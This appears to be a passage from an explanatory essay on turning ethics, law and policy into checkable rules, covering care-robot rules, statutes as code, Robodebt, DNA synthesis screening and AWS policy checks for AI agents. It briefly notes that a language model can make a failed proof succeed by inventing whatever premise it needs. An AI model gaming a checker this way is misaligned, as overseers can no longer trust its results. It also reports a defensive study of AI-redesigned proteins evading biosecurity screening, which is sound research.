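Along with the rules, people have to tell the second tool what the robot must remain able to do and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The tool could find the problem with unconscious users only because the robot's stated purpose included calling on their behalf, and the rules would have passed if nobody had thought of such users.

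A third check compares the rules with a model of the robot's design. In one version, engineers had designed the robot to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and more than four minutes passed before the robot called. None of the checks can establish that the robot will recognise a fall, or that it won't mistake someone exercising on the carpet for an injured person.

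### Whether a list of exceptions can be complete

The revised fall rule still goes wrong for a person who is awake but confused after hitting their head. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat, but this one isn't an autonomous decision. Engineers could add another clause for confusion, but it wouldn't cover a clear-headed user who refuses help because a violent relative is listening. That refusal may even be a reason to call.

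Moral particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, believe this process never ends. They argue that a fact in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. If so, no finite list of "unless" clauses can capture everything that matters morally. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who similarly thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding to it.

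The usual reply is that a robot needs adequate rules for a limited role, not a complete ethics. Bringsjord and colleagues consider it unfair to ask whether their approach would work for any robot anywhere. They recommend against giving a robot any life-or-death job for which people can't write an ethical code. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules cover a system's responses to particular conditions and don't set its overall goals. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) says that an ethical review of the whole system is still essential.

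This reply is partly right, since a robot that helps with cooking doesn't need a theory of just war. But a limited role restricts the robot's actions much more than the events around it. Even a robot that can only call for help may encounter every situation that can leave a person on the floor.

How serious the mistakes are may matter more than the size of the robot's role. Designers can have the robot call for help whenever it is in doubt, because a missed call may lead to a death and a needless one usually leads only to an unwanted visit. The rules can then be adequate even if some exceptions are missing. This doesn't work when both kinds of mistake are serious. For example, if a confused person wants to go out on a winter night, the robot would violate their freedom by locking the door, but they might die if it let them out.

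In such cases the people drawing up the rules may not agree. Calinescu and colleagues would then cancel the robot, which they consider a good outcome because it prevents a robot that might violate people's norms. Cancelling robots also means the method covers fewer tasks.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a drowsy user might count as 40 percent responsive. This helps with vague terms, but someone must still choose the percentages, and it can't supply an exception that nobody has thought of.

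### Language models and deontic logic

A language model can respond to a situation that no rule mentions, so it might help find missing exceptions or apply norms to new cases. Researchers have begun to test how well these models reason about duties.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on simple deontic inferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 84 percent right without examples and 97 percent after seeing one example of each pattern. Most models did worse on the step from "must" to "may", though they tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Wording was part of the reason. For example, one question asked whether "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", and a careful person might also answer no.

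Some questions have no settled answer. For example, in standard deontic logic, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", because in every world where you tell the truth, you either tell the truth or lie. Most people find this inference absurd. The researchers counted it as wrong, but the models tended to accept it.

Translating whole bodies of rules is harder. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tests how well models turn legal texts into defeasible rules. In *DeonticBench* (2026), Dou, Brena and colleagues report a best score of 44.4 percent on difficult tax calculations.

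Farjami and colleagues combined language models with the proof assistant Isabelle. A model translated an ethical argument into logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the argument and tried again, up to three times. GPT-4o achieved the best result on 103 cases, 77.67 percent, using standard deontic logic, which fails on Chisholm's puzzle about broken duties. The models made more syntax errors with the dyadic logics, which can handle the puzzle, though newer models may make fewer.

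The success rate also counts arguments that became provable only after the model revised them. A model can repair a failed proof by adding whatever premise it needs, true or not, such as the claim that a confused patient's refusal is no reason to withhold treatment.

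## Tax and benefit law as computer code

Statutes are already written as rules with conditions and exceptions, so they look easier to recast than a care robot's duties. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes an early attempt, a 1956 article in which Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from legislation. He worked out by hand that two sections of US tax law were equivalent, but he accepted that courts would always have to fill some gaps.

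### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 logical rules that a computer can run. The team chose this Act partly because courts had not yet built up case law about it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without legal help.

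The Act's first clause covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect on 1 January 1983. Slightly simplified, the program's version is:

x is a British citizen if

- x was born in the UK,
- x was born on date y,
- y is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- on date y, a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

The program tests whether someone called Peter is a citizen by working backwards from the conclusion that he is. It asks the user where and when Peter was born and who his father is. It then has to establish whether the father was a citizen on the day Peter was born, which leads to questions about the father's birth. It can show which rules and answers led to its conclusion, so a person can check each step.

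The first version of a rule often had to change when the translation reached a later part of the Act. One section defines a man as the father of only his legitimate children, and another allows children to become legitimate when their parents marry. The program therefore had to determine who counted as a parent on a particular date, and Sadri had to revise every rule about parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error. They noted that axioms cannot be justified as rigorously as theorems can be derived from them.

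The Act also leaves phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. The program treats such a condition as met and states it in the answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." It handles official discretion similarly. A minister may replace a twelve-month limit with one of six years in special circumstances, so the program has a second rule that applies only if the minister has done so.

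For most people born in Britain, citizenship depends on dates, places and their parents' status, and the program can do nearly all the reasoning needed to determine it. But if an applicant and the government disagree about the applicant's character, the program cannot help resolve the dispute.

### A baby whose parents are unknown

Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". This clause is hard to translate because the program treats any statement it cannot prove as false.

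If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program cannot prove that either parent qualifies. In a straightforward translation of the Act, it therefore infers that neither does. That counts as showing the contrary, so the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by requiring positive information that neither parent qualifies, so that without such information the baby is a citizen.

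Their work also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the baby's citizenship should presumably end, but the Act doesn't provide for this. Translating a law into logic can reveal such a gap, but only a legislature or court has the authority to fill it.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge. This uncertainty, known as open texture, also made "good reason" for hard braking difficult to formalise.

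He did not think better drafting could remove it, because lawmakers have not decided what they want in cases they have never considered. The people who banned vehicles may have wanted to keep the park quiet, without ever weighing quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. A programmer could settle the toy car case by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but that definition would also ban electric wheelchairs.

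The legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even Hart's core cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Although the truck is a vehicle, it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it.

If Fuller is right, labelling a few vague phrases and asking a person about them is not enough, because an apparently clear term may also need judgement. "Newborn" looks more exact than "good character", but the program must still return yes or no for a five-week-old baby. Hart could reply that most cases are clear, and that rules would be useless if they weren't. If he is right, translation into code should work best where nearly every case falls in the core.

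### General rules and exceptions in Catala

Merigoux and colleagues consider only "computational law", such as taxes and family benefits, where the law mostly describes a calculation. Governments often get even these calculations wrong. The French military's pay rules include 174 bonuses and supplements, and a failed attempt to modernise its payroll software left some families with a payment of three cents. In the United States, nearly a million people received the wrong pandemic payment or none because of a programming error.

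One reason is that programmers normally handle special cases first and the general case last, while a statute usually starts with the general rule and may not give the exceptions until much later.

Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as an example. It exempts the profit from selling a home if the seller has owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000. The next raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it for a different sale in the past two years. A single person who makes a $300,000 profit would therefore pay tax on $50,000, or on the full $300,000 if she had used the exemption for another sale eighteen months earlier.

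Catala is a programming language that lets people write a law's general rule and its exceptions in the order they appear in the law. *CUTECat* (2024), a later paper on testing Catala programs, explains that these can be in different parts of the code, each beside the legal text it translates. A lawyer can then compare the code with the law paragraph by paragraph. Catala is based on default logic, in which a rule applies unless one of its exceptions does, like the "unless" clauses for care robots. If several rules apply, a ranking determines which one takes precedence.

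Catala's developers proved the core steps of its compiler correct in F\*, a proof assistant. This gives good reason to trust that the finished program follows the Catala code. The proof doesn't cover whether the Catala code follows the statute, so lawyers and programmers still have to check that by reading both. They worked in pairs on section 121, and the first 15 percent took four two-hour sessions.

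### An error in the French benefits simulator

French family benefits were a larger test. The amount depends on the number and ages of the children, the household's income, custody arrangements and where the family lives. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. In Catala they took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

Merigoux and colleagues compared their program with the government's online simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers read its source code, part of a public project called OpenFisca. They noticed that the code omitted an article under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

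The researchers found this error because translating the law forced them to work through every article. Neither proofs nor the tests revealed it, which suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from careful reading.

The researchers also tested whether lawyers could check Catala code. Eighteen law graduate students in Paris, none with programming experience, read the code for the beginning of section 121, in which the researchers had deliberately replaced a "less than or equal" sign with "greater than or equal". This kind of error could turn "two years or more" into "two years or less". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven had spotted the error.

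Merigoux and colleagues find this result very encouraging, given that the students had a two-hour introduction. Still, five people were willing to certify code with a condition reversed. French students reading American tax law are not a fair test of how specialists would perform, but the result resembles the experiments with temporal logic, in which people often approved faulty specifications.

Catala programs can be converted into other programming languages, so an agency could add a Catala program to its existing system. The Catala program for family benefits already runs its own online simulator. Merigoux and an earlier team showed the need for such programs when they found that France computed its income tax with 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language that only a handful of experts could maintain. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, another language for French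 tax law, which is also meant to follow the law "section by section, clause by clause".

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks even easier to program than a tax, because the program only has to compare two numbers. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* explains, speeding is an offence whatever the driver intended, so the program doesn't have to judge the driver's state of mind.

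Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this idea in a paper presented at the 2013 We Robot conference (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue speeding tickets from the data. One group was told to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a more detailed specification that had been through legal review.

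All the programmers had the same speed readings and limits, but their programs issued anything from no tickets at all to one for every reading above the limit. The detailed specification reduced the differences without eliminating them.

Much of the disagreement was over whether each reading above the speed limit is a separate offence or whether consecutive readings form a single one. The question appears in a passage from the paper on Slashdot, and a speed limit doesn't answer it. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver speeds for ten minutes, a program that counts each reading would issue 600 tickets, while one that counts unbroken periods of speeding would issue one. If the driver slowed to the limit for a second halfway through, the second program would issue two.

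Police officers rarely face this question, because they normally write one ticket when they stop a speeding driver. The law could leave the question unanswered as long as people enforced it. Hartzog, quoted in Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots*, said that converting a simple law into code was "significantly more complicated than one thought".

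A theorem prover could verify any of these programs against its programmer's interpretation of the law. All the proofs would be valid, but the driver could still owe nothing or face hundreds of fines, depending on the program. The better results from the detailed specification suggest that someone with legal authority should settle questions of interpretation before programmers start work. But that person would be making part of the law, which raises the question of whether the public should be consulted.

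### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that the rule itself can be wrong. It used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their wages. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual pay figures from employers. The system divided a person's pay evenly over the period an employer had given, often the whole year, and compared the result with the person's reports.

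A simplified example, with invented benefit rates, shows why this fails. A woman earns $2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and spends the remaining sixteen fortnights of the year on benefits. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She reports everything correctly.

| Each fortnight | In work (10 fortnights) | Out of work (16 fortnights) |
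|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,600 | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit based on averaged pay | Not claimed | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

She owes nothing, but Robodebt averages her annual pay of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the sixteen fortnights when she had no work, and bills her for $7,200. It could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to $7,920.

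Averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, explains that the Social Security Act based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, to support people when they had little or no money, even if they had earned more at another time of year.

The government initially identified 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, but after September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme. According to report extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion of debts. The inquiry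 also knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims.

### What verification would have changed

Robodebt's software was not formally verified, and it had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice if it failed to match an employer's name. Verification might have prevented these faults.

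Formal verification would not have prevented the debt in the example. "Divide annual pay by 26" is a short, exact specification, and proving that the software met it would have been easy. The woman would still have received a demand for $7,200, because the proof would have shown only that the software did this calculation correctly.

A specification based on the Act would instead have required her income for each fortnight, but the tax office had only an annual figure. Anyone trying to prove that averaging always gives the lawful result would have failed, because her case is a counterexample. Averaging is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a few badly chosen tests could have made it look reliable.

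When people didn't reply, the system presumed that they had earned the average. This turned missing information into a conclusion against the person, much as the simple translation of the Nationality Act did when parents were unknown. Early trials had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some had moved, and others could not get payslips from employers that had closed. Parliament had written a presumption into the Nationality Act to protect abandoned babies, but no law allowed officials to presume average earnings when a person didn't reply.

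Lawyers at the Department of Social Services noticed this problem without a proof assistant, warning in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

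A formal specification can therefore help only if someone independent can compare it with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider empowering a public body to audit such systems. Outside experts who had the averaging rule could have worked out an example like the one above in a few minutes, without seeing anyone's private records.

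### Letting AI translate the statute

Translating statutes by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues estimated that a small team could translate the whole US tax code in a few years, and they reported in 2021 that attempts to automate the translation with language-processing software had so far failed. Language models can now draft the code, but Dou and colleagues' tax tests showed that they are not yet reliable enough to work without review.

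Drafts that take little effort to produce could still help people find mistakes. As with alternative formulas in temporal logic, a program could search for cases in which two translations of a statute give different results. For example, the Catala and OpenFisca versions of French family benefits would give different results for a high-income family with one child in an overseas territory. A lawyer who saw that case would know which article to look up without reading either program.

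*CUTECat* applies a related technique, concolic execution, to Catala programs. A tool runs the program on actual values, records each condition the program checks, and then chooses new values that change the result of a condition. For section 121, it might produce one seller who has lived in the house for exactly two years and another who moved out one day short of that. These boundary cases would help catch a reversed sign like the one most of the confident students missed.

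When two translations disagree, the reason may be that the law has no settled answer. The 52 programmers disagreed about how many tickets to issue, and neither another person nor an AI would have had the authority to decide between them by writing another translation.

An AI system may also perfectly translate the wrong text, such as a department's internal rules instead of the statute. In Robodebt's case, the result would have been a program that correctly implemented unlawful income averaging.

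## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA can order it from a company or make it on a benchtop machine. An order is written in the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's building blocks. Almost all orders are for ordinary research, but someone could ask for part of a dangerous virus, so many companies screen orders before filling them.

Both sides of the dispute over formal proof use DNA synthesis as an example. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson replies that nobody can model what a new sequence would do in a human body. Both can be right, because the proof would cover what the machine can make, not what a sequence does in the body.

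### Matching a list and causing harm

An order passes a list check if no stretch of it matches an entry on a list of known hazards. Suppose the list contains only GTAC and a customer orders ACGTAC. The four-letter stretches of the order are ACGT, CGTA and GTAC. The last is on the list, so the checker rejects the order. In general, an order s passes if w ∉ D for every stretch w of s, where D is the list and ∉ means "is not in".

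This specification refers only to texts, so it needs no model of the human body. A program can check each order directly. A proof could also show that a machine's software never starts work on an order that fails the check.

"Nobody can use this DNA to cause harm" is a much larger claim. It covers the effects on anyone who might be exposed and everything anyone might do with the DNA, including combining it with other material. No existing world model covers all of this.

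Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless state their DNA example as a claim about harm. Their specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease, and the AI would verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson was therefore answering a claim that proponents had made, although his answer doesn't count against the narrower proposal to block particular pathogens.

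The specification also requires the system to accept sequences that could benefit human health. Without this requirement, a system that refused every order would meet the specification. But the two requirements can conflict. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need sequences from a dangerous virus, and someone else could misuse those sequences. The sequence is the same in both cases, so no check of the sequence alone can satisfy both requirements.

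### Who decides what is on the list

Screening companies generally compare an order, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that they flag an order for further review if the resemblance exceeds a set threshold. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

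SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, looks for exact matches instead. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA's developers prepare the list of sequences to match. They divide the sequences of known hazards into short stretches and, for some of these, add variants that they predict would still work. They then remove stretches that also occur in harmless organisms, to avoid false alarms. Preparing the list takes biological judgement, but the computer only has to compare text when it screens an order.

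Governments decide part of SecureDNA's list, which includes the toxins and pathogens on the export-control lists of the EU, China and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate such controls. SecureDNA's developers add viruses that scientists have described as possible causes of a pandemic, and all known viruses that make people ill. Each entry has a regional tag so the system can apply local rules.

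These rules affect the result as much as the biology does. In a trial on real orders, 36 percent of the genes with relevant matches came from viruses that can spread between people but are not currently regulated. SecureDNA would have alerted the company and let those orders through. If a government started regulating one of these viruses, the same order could be refused even though the danger had not changed.

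### Comparing two secrets

Customers want to keep their orders private because a sequence may be a trade secret. SecureDNA also wants to keep its list private, since an entry for a newly discovered threat could suggest it to someone who would misuse it. The system therefore has to compare the order with the list without revealing either to the other party.

SecureDNA puts short stretches of the ordered DNA and of known hazardous sequences through a hash function and compares the resulting codes. The function uses a secret key held by separate computers called keyservers. The codes are hard to reverse directly, but the stretches are so short that, without the key, someone could compute the code for every possible stretch and look up which one produced a given code.

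A small example shows how a keyserver can apply its key to a number it never sees. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The synthesis machine hashes a stretch of DNA and gets 2. It picks a random secret number, 3, and sends the keyserver 2³, which is 8.
2. The keyserver's key is 5. It calculates 8⁵, which leaves 16, and sends that back.
3. The machine removes its disguise by calculating 16⁴, which leaves 9.

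The result is the same as 2⁵, which is 32 and also leaves 9. The fourth power undoes the third because 3 × 4 = 12 and powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the twelfth power equals the first. The machine now has the keyed code for its stretch of DNA but not the key, and the keyserver received only the disguised number 8. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody could feasibly work out the key.

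The hazard database holds keyed codes made in the same way, so it can check whether the code 9 is among them without receiving any DNA sequences. SecureDNA splits the key among several keyservers, so someone who breaks into one does not get the key.

The database also returns a signed and dated record showing which version of the list it used. A company can use this record to prove that it screened an order, but not that the order was harmless.

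### The proofs and the running system

Cryptographers have proved that this method is secure in the abstract. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, were the first to formally analyze the protocols that SecureDNA actually runs. They had to reconstruct the protocols partly from about 64,000 lines of source code because the written descriptions were not detailed enough.

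Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in a step that was supposed to let the synthesis machine and SecureDNA's servers confirm each other's identity. The step confirmed the servers' identity but not the machine's. If a server had been corrupted, an attacker could have used this flaw to bypass limits that protect the secrecy of the list. Sherman and colleagues considered the risk low, and SecureDNA adopted their repair in version 1.1.0.

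The flaw didn't contradict the earlier proofs, which concerned the cryptography. Like most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems, it was in a part that the proofs didn't cover.

The cryptographic proofs also don't cover whether a machine always identifies matches correctly. Sherman and colleagues analysed models of the protocols, not every line of the program, and did not review the biology. Confidence in the list property therefore still depends partly on testing and trust, even though the property is simple enough to prove.

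Secrecy makes the specification harder to audit. The Robodebt inquiry wanted independent experts to be able to read the rules behind automated decisions, but SecureDNA is designed so that nobody needs to know its whole list. Outsiders can submit known hazards and see whether the system catches them, as its developers did with sequences from every species on the US, EU and Australia Group control lists. This test can find a missing entry only if the tester knows it should be there.

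SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy matters less than it might seem, because public documents already describe most known hazards. That makes most of the list easier to audit, but not the new threats or predicted variants, which depend most on the curators' judgement.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

DNA acts in the body largely through proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines how it works. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a protein may keep its function even if its chain no longer closely resembles the original. AI design tools help researchers find such alternatives, for example to make better medicines.

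In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software would recognise redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The Microsoft-led team worked with DNA synthesis companies and suppliers of screening software. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins and ran simulated tests.

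The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, though some tools did better than others. The team then helped develop and install fixes. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion report, gives an average detection rate of 97 percent after the fixes. This figure covers only the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work, not all 76,000.

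Formal verification of the old software would not have prevented the misses. The redesigned proteins were not similar enough to anything on the lists, so a program that followed its matching rule perfectly would have let them through. The team had to change the rule, which means the fault was in the specification.

The remaining 3 percent may be less alarming than it sounds, because a computer's prediction that a protein would work doesn't show that it does. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. It suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired screens. In their own tests, the latest versions of the screening tools held up well against widely used design software.

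But they also warn that resemblance only correlates with function. If future software can design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones, list-based screening will no longer be effective against them. Researchers are developing programs to predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting future proteins of concern a significant challenge.

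This is good evidence for Dickson's doubts about modelling, because a reliable predictor of function would be a first step towards checking for harm. Even that predictor would not show what a customer intended to do with the DNA.

### Refusing whatever nobody has shown to be harmless

As a fallback, proponents can reverse the burden of proof. Omohundro suggested in his reply to Dickson that a machine might make only sequences that a governing body had signed as safe. Checking a signature is easy, so engineers could specify and prove this property without a model of the human body. The machine would not make a newly designed toxin unless the governing body had signed it, even if the toxin was missing from every list of known hazards.

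The people who sign would still have to answer the hard question of whether a new sequence is safe. The proof would show only that the machine followed their decision. Ammann's test of whether a virus could enter human cells would automate only part of that decision.

Such a rule could refuse harmless orders, and nobody seems to have measured how many. SecureDNA's trial gives a starting point for an estimate. Baum and colleagues screened more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system flagged 0.91 percent of the genes and would have refused 0.41 percent. The developers estimate that it would at first refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

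They also report no random false alarms, because every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard. This definition of a false alarm is narrow, since a gene can come from a dangerous organism without being dangerous itself. *Beyond sequence similarity* lists flags on harmless sequences from regulated organisms among the weaknesses of current screening.

A rule that refused every sequence not shown to be harmless would block many more orders. About 6 million of the 67 million letters, or 9 percent, were for data storage, in which DNA holds computer files instead of genes. SecureDNA flagged none of these orders. Their sequences don't match any known organism, so the strict rule would refuse them all unless someone could show that whole classes of them are safe. It would also refuse orders for newly designed proteins, including those meant as medicines, until someone had assessed each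 protein. Testing a new protein usually requires making it first, so researchers might be unable to get the evidence the rule requires.

The lost sales would be small compared with the damage from a pandemic. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* values the world market for DNA synthesis at $5.95 billion in 2026, so refusing a tenth of orders by value would cost companies roughly $600 million a year. Delays to research would do more harm than the lost sales, since some of that research is on vaccines and treatments for the same diseases the rule is meant to prevent.

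A less drastic rule is to refuse only orders that resemble a known hazard and let approved laboratories apply for exemptions. In SecureDNA's version, a laboratory working on a poultry vaccine asks its biosafety officer for permission to order dangerous strains of bird flu. If the officer approves, the laboratory's members can order those sequences by proving their identity with a physical security key. This resolves the conflict in Dalrymple and colleagues' specification because the decision depends on who is ordering as well as what they order. The program checks that the approval is genuine, but the officer has to judge whether to grant it.

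This seems a better tradeoff than refusing everything unfamiliar, at least while design tools struggle to make working proteins that look nothing like natural ones. If the tools improve, the case for a stricter rule will become stronger, but the rule would also block more legitimate orders, because more of them will be for designs nobody has seen before.

### What the law requires

A proof about one machine's screening gives no protection if a customer uses a machine that does not screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association, screen voluntarily. Baum and colleagues say these members screen about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis.

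Sherman and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the US health department's guidance was not binding and that no law required screening. The White House science office issued a framework in 2024 that describes what screening tools should be able to detect and recommends a stricter standard by October 2026. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the EU, the United States and New Zealand have put forward guidance or legislation for systematic screening, but criticises these efforts for still relying on lists of known pathogens.

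Relying on a list is understandable, because an inspector can test whether a company checks its orders against it. A law that banned making any DNA that could cause harm would leave companies to guess what it covered, and no existing program could work it out for them.

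## Company policies as checked rules for AI agents

An AI agent that handles refunds or cancels flights receives a conversation and has to follow a company policy, both in ordinary language, whereas a DNA screening program receives a string of letters. Researchers and at least one large vendor now translate such policies into logic so that a program can check each answer or action against them.

### A refund rule, from English to verdict

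Suppose a shop's policy reads, "You can have a full refund on a faulty product if you report the fault within 30 days of delivery." A customer's kettle arrives on 1 March. On 20 March she writes that it makes a funny noise. On 10 April she writes that it has stopped working and asks for her money back. The shop's chatbot replies that she can have a full refund.

Checking this reply takes four steps:

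1. The shop, usually with help from a language model, turns the policy into variables and a rule. Here the variables are *faulty*, *reported_in_time* and *refund_due*, each of which is true or false. The rule is faulty ∧ reported_in_time ⇒ refund_due.
2. A language model reads the conversation and gives the first two variables their values. To set *reported_in_time*, it has to decide whether a remark about a funny noise was a report of a fault.
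3. The model translates the chatbot's reply into the claim that *refund_due* is true.
4. A solver checks whether the claim could be false while the rule and the values hold. If the model decided that she reported the fault in time, it couldn't, so the reply is valid.

Only the fourth step is exact. In the second step, a language model uses judgement to answer the question that the customer and the shop would argue about.

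The shop could replace *reported_in_time* with a number of days calculated from its records. The solver would then compare the 30-day limit with 19 days if the first message was the report, or with 40 days if the second was. But someone still has to decide which message was the report.

The rule in step 1 also doesn't specify when a refund isn't due, although most readers would take the English to mean "only if". A second rule, refund_due ⇒ faulty ∧ reported_in_time, adds that restriction. The table shows the solver's result for the chatbot's promise of a refund.

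| Model's reading of the first message | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| It reported a fault | Valid | Valid |
| It did not report a fault | Could be true or false | Invalid |

With the first rule alone, the solver would never reject a promised refund, even for a customer who first complained after two years.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a product that works this way. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. The product also scores how completely and accurately the rules reflect the document, and links each rule to the sentences it came from. This lets someone who can't read logic compare the rules with the document.

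When a chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the conversation into values for the policy's variables, and a solver checks the result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the product's confidence in a translation is the share of models that agree on it. If too few agree, the product returns the competing translations with a case in which they lead to different results, and the company can ask its customer which one is right. But confidence can be 100 percent even when the translation is wrong, for example if every model mistakes the funny noise for a fault report.

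AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. It advises writing detailed descriptions of the variables, for example by telling the models to convert "2 years" of service into 24 months.

Even a careful description of a variable can conflict with a rule that uses it. In one AWS example, full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months, which becomes the condition that *tenureMonths* is greater than 12. The recommended description defines *tenureMonths* as the number of complete months worked. A full-time employee who has worked for a year and three weeks should qualify, but she has completed only 12 months, so she doesn't meet the condition until she has worked for 13.

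A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may be found valid. The product will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, but the company has to act on that list, because the product reports findings but doesn't block anything.

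The 99 percent figure in the title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) is the vendor's own claim, and "up to" makes it a best case, not an average. An independent test would have to start from real conversations and have people judge the translations, because AWS does not expect errors in the solver's step.

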